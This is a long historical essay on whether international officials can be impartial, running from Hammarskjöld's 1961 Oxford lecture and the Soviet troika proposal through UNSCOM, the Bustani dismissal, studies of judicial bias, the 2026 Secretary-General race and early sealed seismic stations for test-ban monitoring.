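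Hammarskjöld put this more bluntly at a press conference on 12 June. He said it might be true, in a deep human sense, that no individual is neutral, because anyone who is worth anything has ideas and ideals that are dear to him. He argued that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action", and added that this took "the right kind of man".

The distinction between a neutral person and a neutral action is a good answer to the claim that impartiality is impossible. A teacher who dislikes a pupil can still add up that pupil's marks correctly. Everyone has political opinions, but Khrushchev's conclusion does not follow from this, because an opinion may have no effect on a particular decision. He needed to show that officials cannot keep their opinions from affecting what they do, and he offered little evidence beyond his complaints about one operation.

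The answer is weaker when the task requires judgment, as the example of the teacher also shows. Arithmetic has one correct result that anyone can check, so the teacher's feelings have little room to affect the mark. But when marking an essay, the teacher has to decide how much a good argument makes up for bad spelling, and may be harder on the disliked pupil without noticing.

Hammarskjöld's test depends on the official knowing his own motives, and a sincere person can be wrong about them. If Hammarskjöld privately regarded Lumumba as an obstacle, as he did according to the American cables, he may have considered this a practical judgement about keeping the Congo operation going. But a preference about who should govern the Congo could have felt much the same to him, and even the strictest self-examination might not have separated the two.

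Hammarskjöld's own conscience also could not ensure the impartiality of decisions that other people took for him, such as Cordier's closure of the airports. His defence therefore holds only if the whole staff is capable of the same self-discipline, or if a superior can tell from several thousand miles away when it is missing.

He seems to have recognised part of this in his annual report of August 1961, where he wrote that "a neutral Secretariat is possible". He argued that anyone of integrity who was not under undue pressure could "readily" act in an international spirit, regardless of his own views. This is rather more confident than his advice at Oxford about constant self-scrutiny. He also directly rejected the idea that a fair staff must contain the right proportion of people from each bloc, arguing that the Secretariat's international character came from its spirit and its protection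 from outside influence, not from its composition.

### What Moscow could check

The previous October, Khrushchev had refused to let the fate of millions depend on an official's conscience. Hammarskjöld now explained how a conscientious official should behave, but not how a suspicious government could recognise one.

An official can be impartial without others being able to verify it. The Soviet government could see what Hammarskjöld decided, what reasons he gave and who benefited, but not which sympathies he had tried to put aside or whether he had succeeded. A clever partisan could have made the same decisions and published the same reasons. The best test would be whether the official applied the same rule in similar cases where it favoured opposite sides, but the Congo provided very few such cases.

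Some of the most persuasive evidence of Hammarskjöld's impartiality was private. Melber (2012) quotes a witness who saw Sir Pierson Dixon, the British ambassador to the UN, ask him during a break in a Security Council debate to make a statement supporting the British position. Hammarskjöld refused. When Dixon told him that there was such a thing as political sense, Hammarskjöld replied, "And there is something called integrity," and closed the door. If the story is accurate, it is the kind of evidence a doubtful Soviet diplomat needed, but the exchange took place in a corridor behind the podium, and Moscow would have had little reason to believe a friendly account of it.

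The evidence against him has the same problem, since historians gained access to the cables about Cordier and Lumumba long after the decisions they describe. Full reporting to the Council, which Hammarskjöld recommended, would have helped if the reports had included what his officials knew beforehand and whom they had spoken to. But he said an official should report as completely "as circumstances permit", and the official would usually decide what circumstances permitted.

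An official who wants to look impartial may also adopt a cruder standard that outsiders can easily check, such as blaming both sides equally. Khalil, in an essay for the same centenary series as Hochschild's, complains that impartiality at the UN has come to mean finding the midpoint between the parties. The organisation condemns the violence and blames both sides equally, even when one has committed far more violations. An official who instead applied the same rule to both sides would have to blame the worse offender more, and that side would probably call him biased.

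None of this means Moscow was right to insist on a veto. If an official's fairness is uncertain, a government has to compare the damage a biased official might do with the damage caused by an executive that cannot act. Hammarskjöld warned that if nobody could be neutral, states would be "thrown back to 1919" and would have to reconsider the experiment of giving common tasks to a common staff. His warning is a reason to accept some risk of bias, and it is more persuasive to a country that depends on the UN than to a nuclear power.

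### The comparison with a judge

Hammarskjöld saw nothing unusual in asking a person with convictions to act neutrally. "Is not every judge professionally under the same obligation?" he asked. The comparison came naturally to him. His father had chaired the League's committee on codifying international law, and his brother Åke had been registrar and briefly a judge of the international court in The Hague, as Schachter notes. Corell, who was a judge in Sweden before becoming the UN's chief lawyer, says he recognised the duty immediately.

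Judges show that people with political opinions can often apply rules to parties they dislike. But states also rely on safeguards beyond a judge's character. In most national systems, the losing party can appeal to a higher court, and a judge with a personal stake in a case has to withdraw. Both sides hear each other's arguments, and the judge usually has detailed statutes and precedents to apply and a duty to explain the result.

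A Secretary-General has few of the safeguards that apply to judges. The Security Council can correct him only if enough members agree and no permanent member objects. He cannot withdraw from a case, because nobody of equal rank can take it over. The rules of the International Court of Justice, which Corell sets out, forbid a judge to hold any political or administrative post, or to decide a case in which he has already taken part. Hammarskjöld's job required him to do both, and in the Congo he had commanded the troops and also interpreted the resolution that governed them.

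The international court is a closer comparison than a national one, and in some ways it supports Hammarskjöld's argument better. Its judgments cannot be appealed and its law is often unsettled, yet governments have used it and generally respected its judges. But it has fifteen judges who decide by majority, and it can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented in some way to its jurisdiction. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose one for the case. The court's founders therefore gave the parties some representation even in a body that exists to apply law, though they gave no judge a veto.

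This arrangement suggests a compromise that neither Hammarskjöld nor Khrushchev proposed for the Secretariat. The Secretary-General might have continued to run the operation while a panel reviewed disputed interpretations of a mandate by majority vote. The panel would have been too slow to decide within hours whether to close a radio station, but it could have examined the decision soon afterwards. An official who expected such a review would have had a reason to keep better records.

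Corell's remedy is less formal. He asks who supervises the supervisors, and answers that international judges need humility because there are few ways to hold them accountable. In an earlier lecture, *The Need for the Rule of Law in International Affairs* (2009), he also argued that a Secretary-General needs critical advisers. Corell most trusted the advisers who questioned his ideas and made him look at a problem again. Such advisers protect against self-deception better than solitary self-examination does, but the Secretary-General chooses them and usually hears them in private, so they give little assurance to a hostile government.

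### Whether a quarrel is evidence of neutrality

Near the end of the lecture, Hammarskjöld made his most questionable claim, that if respect for law and truth brought an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict was "a sign of his neutrality" and not of a failure to observe it. Corell similarly asks whether a dispute between a Secretary-General and a major power might be "a sign of health".

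Hammarskjöld had defended this principle before the Congo crisis, including against Western governments. In 1955 he told students at Johns Hopkins University that international service would expose them to conflicts and require courage. In October 1956, when he was offending Britain and France, he told the Council that impartiality "may not degenerate into a policy of expediency".

Read strictly, Hammarskjöld's claim is also conditional. He said only that a quarrel caused by integrity is consistent with neutrality, not that every quarrel proves an official neutral. That is true, but it doesn't help an outsider, who would first have to know that integrity had caused the quarrel. If supporters drop the condition, the claim becomes impossible to test, because both agreement with the Secretary-General and anger at him would count as proof that he was fair.

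An example with invented figures shows what an observer can infer from a quarrel. Suppose an official is equally likely to be even-handed or to lean towards the West. An even-handed official has a 60% chance of a serious quarrel with Moscow during his term and, independently, a 60% chance of one with Washington. For an official who leans west, the chances are 90% with Moscow and 20% with Washington.

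If the observer knows only that the official has quarrelled with Moscow, the probability that he is even-handed falls from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, so the quarrel is weak evidence of bias. If he has quarrelled with both governments, the probability rises to (0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 67%. If he has quarrelled with Moscow and stayed on good terms with Washington, it falls to 25%.

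The figures are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend much on them. An official's conflicts with governments are evidence of neutrality when they come from several sides. Hammarskjöld's record was mixed. He had opposed Britain and France over Suez, and his demands for a Belgian withdrawal from the Congo had offended the Belgian government. But the United States had also opposed the Suez attack, and by May 1961 he had not broken with it publicly as he had with the Soviet Union. A fair observer could take Suez as good evidence that he did not serve the Western powers in general, and still be unsure how he would treat an American interest.

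### The Western critics

Hammarskjöld ended with an objection from "Western circles", without saying who had made it. According to these critics, the Secretariat was moving towards international thought and action while the member states were moving away from it. They argued that the growing gap would make the two hostile to each other and increase the tension that the UN was supposed to reduce. They concluded that governments should replace the international staff with an intergovernmental one, whose members would not promote an internationalism that their own countries disliked.

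Hammarskjöld found it surprising that anyone could regard the international civil service as a cause of tension. He said that giving in to nationalism in this way might prove to be "the Munich of international co-operation", a reference to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and that peace might be lost as a result. The comparison was powerful for a British audience, but it did not answer the critics' practical point. An organisation that expects more cooperation than its members will give may indeed provoke them into withdrawing support, as the Soviet Union had done with Lie and was doing with Hammarskjöld.

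These critics, who were not accusing the staff of favouring one country over another, also raised a problem that the distinction between persons and actions does not solve. An official can be completely fair between Moscow and Washington and still want a stronger United Nations, and a government that wants a weaker one may see that preference as partisan.

Hammarskjöld's best answer was that all the member states had accepted the Charter, so an official who serves its principles is not imposing an ideology of his own. This is convincing when the Charter is clear, but less so when the official has to choose between a broad and a narrow reading of his own powers, because that choice also decides how much authority he will have the next time governments disagree.

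## The settlement of 1961 and the record of international officials since

When Hammarskjöld spoke at Oxford in May 1961, a committee of experts was finishing a review of the Secretariat. The General Assembly had ordered the review in December 1959, before the Congo crisis, to find savings. The Assembly asked for six experts, but Hammarskjöld appointed eight. He explained in the United Nations' *Organization and Work of the Secretariat* (1960) that he thought six could not represent enough regions. The eight came from Britain, Colombia, France, Ghana, India, the Soviet Union, the United Arab Republic and the United States. By the time they began drafting, Khrushchev had turned the review into an argument about who should run the UN.

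### The experts and the top posts

In *General Considerations on Work and Organization of Secretariat*, a confidential paper for the committee, Goodrich (1961) asked whether the idea of a neutral staff recruited on merit needed revising. Member states differed more in ideology than they had in 1945, and officials had a larger part in making policy. Goodrich also wanted the Secretary-General to have enough political support from his senior staff to avoid attacks that damaged his office.

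According to a draft of the committee's report, kept in the same file as Goodrich's paper, A. A. Fomin of the Soviet foreign ministry wanted to replace the Secretary-General with three people and divide the whole staff equally among the three groups of states. The other experts replied that the committee could not consider this because it would require changing the Charter. They were right about the law, but their reply let them avoid saying whether there was any truth in Khrushchev's claim that no international official can be impartial.

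Fomin also made the more practical complaint that the Secretary-General's own offices, where half of the fourteen under-secretaries at headquarters worked, handled political questions that should have gone to the Department of Political and Security Council Affairs. By custom a Soviet official headed that department, so Moscow held a post that looked important while the Secretary-General's offices did much of its work.

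The draft suggests that this was deliberate. The committee wanted to put the UN's political work in one department. But as long as the permanent members were at odds, the committee would leave field missions and some other political work with the Secretary-General personally, unless the department's head came from a country without a permanent seat. The experts who refused to discuss Khrushchev's plan therefore accepted part of his reasoning, since they were unwilling to give this work to an American or Soviet official, however honest he was.

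They also agreed that the office had become too personal. About 30 officials reported directly to the Secretary-General, which the draft called an "almost intolerable burden". It proposed seven or eight deputies, who would each run a group of departments and leave office when the Secretary-General did. C. S. Venkatachar, the Indian expert, wanted senior colleagues who would not be "dwarfed by him as his subordinates". Three former presidents of the Assembly had already advised against deputies, warning that a group of three would tend to become a "directorate of three".

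The committee submitted its final report, the United Nations' *Review of the activities and organization of the Secretariat* (1961), on 14 June. The experts from Ghana, India and the United Arab Republic had by then settled on three deputies representing "the main political trends in the world today". On 3 July, Hammarskjöld rejected both this and the Soviet demand to divide every post in three, according to The Press' *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* (1961). He said such a grouping would violate the Charter and the principle of wide geographical recruitment, and that nobody could justify it "on grounds of equity".

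Equity was a strong argument against the Soviet plan for the staff. The Secretariat had about 1,500 professional posts in 1962, according to *U Thant*, a chapter in a history of the Secretariat. A third would have been about 500. The UN's rules entitled the Soviet Union itself to between 170 and 220, and it filled far fewer. Equity was a weaker argument against three deputies, since nobody can divide three posts fairly among a hundred countries.

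Hammarskjöld's alternative was also a partial concession. He proposed five assistant secretaries-general for political work and nine for administration. Of the five political officials, one would be American, one Soviet, and three from countries outside the blocs. The following month he wrote that a fair staff did not need the right proportion from each bloc, though he had suggested a proportion for the officials closest to him. Unlike in Khrushchev's plan, these officials could not block him.

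### From three heads to one

Hammarskjöld died on 18 September 1961, when his aircraft crashed near Ndola in Northern Rhodesia as he flew to meet Tshombe. He had no deputy to take over, so the UN had no Secretary-General.

Moscow first suggested that three serving under-secretaries, Georgy Arkadev of the Soviet Union, Ralph Bunche of the United States and Chakravarthi Narasimhan of India, run the Secretariat together for the time being. By 1 October it was instead proposing a single provisional head with three deputies, according to *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped* (The Press, 1961). The Soviet delegation said that no deputy would have a veto, but the head would have to "seek to achieve mutual agreement" with all of them on major questions.

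American delegates feared that Moscow would later read this phrase as a veto. *East-West Deadlock On U.N. Secretariat Issue* (The Press, 1961) reports that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, called the offer "no real compromise". His suspicion was reasonable after Tsarapkin's vague answers in Geneva. Still, a duty to seek agreement does not require reaching it, and the West could have tested the offer by asking for a sentence that let the head decide when the talks failed.

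Washington and London were also trying to change the rules in their own favour. They argued that the Assembly could appoint an interim head without the Security Council. This would have removed the Soviet veto over the choice, as the extension of Lie's term had in 1950. Moscow raised the same legal objection as in 1950, and it was a good one unless an interim head differed from a Secretary-General.

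Later in October the two sides were arguing about how many assistants the Secretary-General should have and whether he must consult them. TIME reported that the Soviet Union would accept a single Secretary-General with three assistants if he had to consult them on every issue, while the United States offered five assistants whom he would not have to consult. Kennedy gave Gromyko a copy of a Russian fable in which a swan, a pike and a crayfish try to pull a cart but cannot move it.

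An assistant who must be consulted can delay an urgent decision by asking for more time. Such a rule would have slowed Cordier down over the Leopoldville airports, but having to explain himself to a Soviet colleague beforehand might also have made him look harder at his own motives. The Western governments thought speed mattered more, a preference that carried little risk for them because most of the hurried decisions had gone their way.

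Moscow cared more about who became Secretary-General than about having a three-member executive. The Soviets had first approached Frederick Boland of Ireland, who did not want the job and took the Burmese ambassador, U Thant, to see Gromyko. According to *U Thant*, Gromyko told them that the Soviet Union would not insist on a three-member executive if the Secretary-General came from a non-Western country. Thant had publicly attacked the three-member plan as a device for weakening the UN.

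Moscow then asked the Security Council to decide the number and even the names of Thant's advisers. Thant refused to let any government dictate his choices. When France pressed him to make one of its nationals his chief of staff, he said the French were free to veto his own appointment. The final agreement let him choose his senior staff after "consultations" with everyone. The Council backed him unanimously, and the Assembly appointed him Acting Secretary-General in November.

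Thant named eight principal advisers, from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria, the Soviet Union, the United Arab Republic and the United States. They met about once a month, and within a year he quietly let the meetings stop.

### What Moscow kept

The Soviet Union dropped its demands for three heads, a veto over daily decisions and the right to approve the Secretary-General's advisers. It kept its veto over the choice of Secretary-General, and it had used the threat of deadlock to get a man from outside the West. It had thus accepted a remedy that Khrushchev dismissed in October 1960, which was to find a better Secretary-General.

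The Soviet Union also refused to pay for the Congo operation, as did France. The operation cost $66 million in six months of 1960 and another $120 million in 1961, when the Secretariat's annual budget was under $70 million. The International Court of Justice advised that peacekeeping costs were ordinary expenses of the UN, and Article 19 of the Charter takes away the Assembly vote of a state that falls two years behind on its contributions. But by 1965 the members had agreed not to count peacekeeping debts when applying this rule. The United States accepted this partly because it might want to withhold money itself. A large contributor could therefore make an operation it disliked much harder to run, but could not stop it.

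Khrushchev came to think that Thant was probably the best Secretary-General Moscow could get, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections to a full term in November 1962, after Thant helped calm the Cuban missile crisis. But before his reappointment in 1966, the Soviets asked for an advisory board with a Soviet member and would have liked Bunche to retire. Thant told them to propose a better candidate if they had one. They did not, and he kept full control of his appointments.

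U Thant's term is some evidence about the causes of the Congo dispute. UN troops ended the secession of Katanga by force in January 1963, which Hammarskjöld had declined to do in August 1960. In 1961 the Security Council had authorised force, first to prevent civil war and then to remove foreign mercenaries. Hammarskjöld did not have that authority in the summer of 1960. The clearer mandate explains the change at least as well as the replacement of a Swedish Secretary-General by a Burmese one.

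Thant also criticised the American war in Vietnam, and his relations with Washington deteriorated. By then he had resisted demands from both superpowers, which did not give him much influence over either but is better evidence of even-handedness than Hammarskjöld's quarrel with only one.

### Soviet officials on loan

The settlement left open who would fill the posts below the Secretary-General. In 1962 Moscow gave Thant lists of 80 positions it wanted for Soviet citizens and proposed that everyone in the Secretariat work on short-term contracts. Thant refused to give up the career staff. Moscow still applied the principle of short-term service to its own citizens, almost all of whom came on secondment and went home to government jobs.

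Arkady Shevchenko's memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) bears out Hammarskjöld's warning about seconded staff. Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, headed the Department of Political and Security Council Affairs from 1973, and he described serving Soviet interests in a post that forbade him to take instructions. He also secretly passed information to the CIA before he defected in April 1978, although his oath of office barred him from serving either government.

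This record supports Khrushchev's remark about neutral men only for officials whose government would not let them be neutral, since Moscow chose the contracts that made their independence difficult.

Vladimir Yakimetz, a seconded Soviet official, joined the UN Secretariat in 1977 on a five-year contract, which the UN later extended to December 1983. In February 1983 he broke with his government, resigning from its service and asking for asylum in the United States. The UN put him on paid leave and barred him from the building. His superiors thought highly of his work and wanted to keep him, but the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, let the contract run out.

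Yakimetz relied on an Assembly resolution of December 1982, under which staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent post. The UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between the organisation and its staff, rejected his claim in 1984. It held that he had been on secondment and that this gave him no right to expect further employment. It also held that the Secretary-General had considered him, although the Secretary-General should have recorded this more clearly.

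The case went to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. On 27 May 1987 the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that the Tribunal had made no error about the Charter. It did not decide whether Pérez de Cuéllar had treated Yakimetz well. The dissenting judges saw no real sign that Pérez de Cuéllar had considered Yakimetz for a career post.

The majority's ruling is defensible as a narrow answer about the Tribunal's reasoning, but the result was bad for the principle in Article 100. A seconded official who can keep his job only while his government is content with him has reason to please that government. Pérez de Cuéllar may have decided on administrative grounds, but a Soviet colleague watching the case would still have concluded that his own job depended on Moscow's approval.

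### Gorbachev's reversal

Mikhail Gorbachev changed the Soviet position within a few months of that opinion. In an article of September 1987 he called for a stronger United Nations and for international verification, under UN authority, of arms agreements and conflict zones. In October the Soviet government said it would pay its UN debts, including nearly $200 million for peacekeeping operations that it had refused to fund. By the end of the decade Moscow had also stopped insisting that its citizens serve only on secondment.

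No new evidence about whether people can be impartial had appeared since 1961, so the Soviet position probably changed because Gorbachev had less to fear from a biased official. He wanted to end the contest with the West, and his government was less secretive. In September 1986, at a meeting of 35 states in Stockholm, the Soviet Union had agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory, with no right to refuse them. No state had to accept more than three of these inspections a year, and Khrushchev had said that more than three would be espionage.

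But the strictest inspections of the period were carried out by the two rivals, not by neutral inspectors. Under the December 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's sites, much as Tsarapkin had once recommended. Gorbachev had given up the secrecy, and perhaps some of the distrust, without having to accept Hammarskjöld's account of the neutral official.

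### American intelligence and the Iraq inspectors

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) provided better evidence for Khrushchev's claim than the Congo operation had. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Rolf Ekéus of Sweden led it until 1997, when Richard Butler of Australia succeeded him. Governments lent it most of its experts and continued to pay them, and the United States provided surveillance flights and other intelligence.

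UNSCOM needed outside help because Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. Iraq admitted only in 1995, after years of denials, that it had produced biological weapons. To learn how the concealment worked, inspectors began listening to the communications of the Iraqi security services, using equipment and analysis from friendly governments.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work for its own purposes. That March the Washington Post described a separate operation, apparently unknown to UNSCOM's leaders. American agents had hidden listening equipment in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and for up to three years had used it to intercept Iraqi military messages. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, usually while obstructing them, and the accusation was correct.

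The abuse could have happened under impartial leaders. Neither Ekéus nor Butler was American, and we need not suppose that either wanted to help the United States overthrow the Iraqi government. Washington owned the equipment and employed the technicians, and UNSCOM could not check everything they installed. Constant self-examination like Hammarskjöld's would not have helped the head of UNSCOM find someone else's transmitter.

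The inspectors were still largely right about Iraq's weapons, and UNSCOM destroyed more of them than the earlier American-led bombing had. But a staff can report accurately on a state and still endanger it, and an Iraqi official worried about an air strike would have cared more about the danger. In December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The targets included security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying.

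The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a new commission whose staff were UN employees, bound by Article 100. Hans Blix, who led it, said that governments could give it intelligence but should expect none in return. In January 2003 he told the Council that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament, which suited the United States. But over the next six weeks he reported that Iraq was cooperating more and that inspectors had found no weapons stockpiles, and he questioned some of the American evidence. The United States invaded in March, and its own investigators later found no stockpiles.

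This is among the better cases for Hammarskjöld's view that an international official can be impartial. Blix was under intense pressure, the question had a factual answer, and his reports changed with the evidence. His task was to find out whether particular objects existed, and he had much less need than Hammarskjöld had in the Congo to decide who should govern a country.

### The removal of José Bustani

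A government can also remove an official it cannot control. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. Member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors and weakened the case for war.

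After Bustani refused to resign, the United States called a special meeting of the member states. On 22 April 2002 they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so it passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 states that took part. The United States paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget and had warned that the organisation's future was at risk.

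Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears complaints from the staff of many other bodies. In July 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, it set aside the decision to dismiss him. The Tribunal held that member states could not end the fixed term of an executive head whenever they lost confidence in him, because this would destroy the independence of the office. They needed serious grounds and a fair procedure, and had provided neither. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the Tribunal awarded him his remaining salary and €50,000 for the injury to his reputation.

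Bustani's own explanation remains a plausible inference, though the American complaints about his management may also have been sincere, and the Tribunal did not need to decide between the two. Its judgment protected his salary better than it protected the inspections. The episode shows a risk in the United States' offer of August 1961 to let seven of eleven members dismiss the administrator of a test ban. Even if a dismissal rule formally treats members equally, a rich member can threaten to withdraw its money while a poor one can only vote, and the official will know this before he makes an unwelcome decision.

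### Measuring bias

*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, examined how the Court's judges had voted in disputes between states since 1946. When a judge's own country was a party, the judge voted for it about 90% of the time. Judges whose countries were not involved voted for each party about half the time.

The study also found strong evidence that judges favoured states about as rich as their own, and weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems. It found little or no sign that they followed military alliances such as NATO or the Warsaw Pact. These results give some support to Khrushchev's claim that officials are not impartial, but he had predicted that they would divide by bloc, and similarity in wealth was a better guide to the judges' votes than shared membership of an alliance.

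Some of the judges' support for their home countries may be innocent. A judge may understand his own country's legal arguments best, and a party that appoints a judge for a single case presumably picks someone sympathetic. But a gap of 40 percentage points is very hard to explain by good arguments alone, since the other judges heard the same arguments.

A judge's bias toward his own country matters less when more judges decide. Suppose that fifteen judges vote independently, and that fourteen are equally likely to support either side while the fifteenth supports his own country 90% of the time. That country then wins about 58% of its cases instead of 50%. If the other party also has a judge equally biased in its favor, the chance returns to 50%. If the biased judge decided alone, his country would win 90% of its cases. Real judges influence one another and respond to the same evidence, so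 these figures only illustrate the effect of numbers, but they may help explain why states have tolerated partial judges on a large bench and might not accept one as sole arbitrator. A majority vote provides much of the protection against partial officials that Khrushchev wanted from a veto, unless most of the bench leans the same way.

Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), which used dissenting votes at the European Court of Human Rights, was more encouraging. It found no evidence that judges favoured their countries' allies or culturally similar countries. Some did favour their own governments, and there was some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to do so. Judges from formerly socialist countries were, if anything, more willing to rule against their own governments. The judges differed mainly over how far a court should defer to governments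 in general, whether Russia's or Britain's.

The finding about careers supports Hammarskjöld's worry about secondment, and Bustani's too. It also undermines Khrushchev's strongest claim, because if nationality or ideology fixed an official's decisions, his job security should make no difference.

Neither study covers the Secretariat, whose officials do not publish votes. In *Who Runs the International System?* (2019), Paul Novosad and Eric Werker counted the nationalities of its senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies, especially the Nordic countries, had far more than their share of posts. Economic power, military power and spending on diplomacy also helped a country win posts, even after accounting for the supply of qualified candidates. American influence declined over the period, but the Secretariat was still closer to the United States than the world as a whole was, judging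 by the countries its senior officials came from.

So Khrushchev was right that the staff leaned west, and it has continued to do so since the Soviet Union collapsed. The study does not measure what these officials did in office. A Norwegian may apply a rule to Washington as strictly as anyone would, and Hammarskjöld's admirers would say that this is why governments keep choosing Scandinavians. But a government outside the West sees only that the officials it must trust usually come from countries friendly to its rivals.

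### Russia and the Secretariat in 2026

The Russian government now makes Khrushchev's complaint against António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal whose second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. On 8 June Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that on Ukraine Guterres was failing to meet the Charter's requirement of impartiality, according to TASS's *UN chief openly playing into West’s hands, doesn’t meet impartiality criterion*.

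Lavrov made a specific argument, and it took the right form, a comparison of two cases. On Ukraine, he said, Guterres spoke only of territorial integrity and treated the self-determination of peoples as irrelevant. In the dispute between the United States and Denmark over Greenland, the UN's leadership had mentioned both Danish territorial integrity and the Greenlanders' right to decide for themselves. If the same rule should apply regardless of who benefits, the difference needs an explanation.

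There is a fairly good reason to treat Greenland differently from the Ukrainian territory Russia occupied. Danish law lets Greenlanders choose independence by a vote, and no foreign army was occupying the island. Russia had invaded Ukraine and organised votes in territory its soldiers held. The General Assembly declared those votes invalid in October 2022, by 143 to 5. A single rule, that people may choose their status freely but no state may take territory by force, covers both cases. Guterres was also repeating what the Assembly had decided, which Hammarskjöld would have considered his duty. If he really told Lavrov only that Greenland was "a different matter", he defended a sound position poorly.

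Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador to the UN, made a stronger point two days later. He accused the Secretariat of "institutional bias" because it would not show Russia the material behind grave accusations against it (Aydogan, 2026, *Russia accuses UN Secretariat of 'institutional bias' over Ukraine reporting*). Officials cited confidentiality, and they may well have had witnesses to protect, particularly from Russia. Moscow's denials about the killings at Bucha also give little reason to expect it to read the evidence fairly. But the UN itself had objected in the 1950s when Washington wanted it to act against American staff on secret evidence. Letting an independent reviewer see the material and report on its quality would answer part of the complaint without exposing anyone.

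According to Kommersant's *Такой генсек нам не нужен* (2026), Moscow again accused Guterres of breaching neutrality and supporting an anti-Russian campaign on 21 September, just before the Assembly's annual debate. NEWS.ru's *В Китае рассказали, как Россия наказала ООН за провокации* reports that Kirill Logvinov, a senior Russian diplomat, wants the next Secretary-General to begin by ending Western dominance of the staff. The figures on senior posts give at least that demand some support.

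Both Russia and Israel have criticized Guterres. Israel barred him from the country in October 2024, complaining that he had not clearly condemned an Iranian missile attack. His quarrels with both governments make him less likely to be the agent of either, though he could have been unfair to both.

### The search for his successor

The veto that Moscow kept in 1961 is now delaying the choice of the next Secretary-General. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. By early November, member states had made eleven nominations and three candidates had withdrawn, according to Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026).

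The Council held its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November and again found no winner. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the results. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade body, had eleven votes in favour and four against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had only eight votes in favour, but only one permanent member voted against her, down from three ten days earlier. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had three permanent members against him. As of 4 December the Council had not agreed on a candidate.

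The Council does not publish who voted how, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia, the United States or another power is blocking Grynspan. A government may also object for reasons unrelated to impartiality. But the poll shows how the founders' safeguard works when the great powers distrust one another. Grynspan has more support than she needs and still cannot be appointed, while a candidate with less support may win because the governments able to block her find her less worrying.

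Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador, the candidate who came last in the poll, promised to serve a single term so that she could make hard choices "without one eye on a second mandate", as Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026) reported. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt even though the other fourteen members of the Council supported him, and every Secretary-General since has known that it could happen again. A single term would remove that pressure on the Secretary-General's independence, although an official might still be thinking about a job at home.

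Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not say what happens if the Council cannot agree. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, has raised the possibility of a caretaker, and some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to fill in. In 1961 the vacancy lasted about six weeks. A caretaker in January 2027 would run the Secretariat without the formal consent of the five permanent members, and any of them could refuse to deal with him, as Moscow refused to deal with Lie.

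## Sealed instruments in place of inspectors, from 1962

In September 1962, while governments argued about whom to trust with inspections, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed in a signed statement that automatic seismic stations help monitor a nuclear test ban. Each station would be a sealed instrument on a state's territory, built to show any tampering. The six were meeting in London at the Pugwash Conference, one of a series at which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. Jacobson and Stein report that they expected the stations to provide enough objective data for an international commission to "need to request very few on-site inspections". Diplomats soon called the stations "black boxes".

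The idea of sealed instruments had already embarrassed the West. In 1959 Western negotiators in Geneva insisted on an international staff for the monitoring stations because, they said, nobody could make instruments tamperproof. Meanwhile a panel of American scientists was recommending large numbers of unmanned stations, and Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction. By the end of 1962 both sides were willing to consider the black boxes, but Moscow hoped they would replace foreign staff and inspectors altogether, while Washington expected them only to reduce the number of visits.

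### What the stations could settle

A seismometer records how the ground beneath it moves. A seismologist can work out where seismic waves started by comparing when the same waves reach several stations. The shape of the waves may also reveal their cause. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake, in which two masses of rock slip past each other, pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But background noise often hides the first movement from a small or distant event, so the record shows that something happened but not what it was.

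On 10 December 1962 the Soviet Union named three possible sites for sealed instruments, near Yakutsk, Kokchetav and Bodaibo. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that all three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect events, but he doubted they would identify many as earthquakes, which would have reduced the need for inspections. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, and thought others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil.

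Even well-placed stations would have left some events unexplained. Kennedy had made this point that autumn in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, and the British government agreed. According to Hansard (1962), Macmillan told Parliament in November that sealed instruments might leave fewer unidentified events but would not "dispose of the need for verification".

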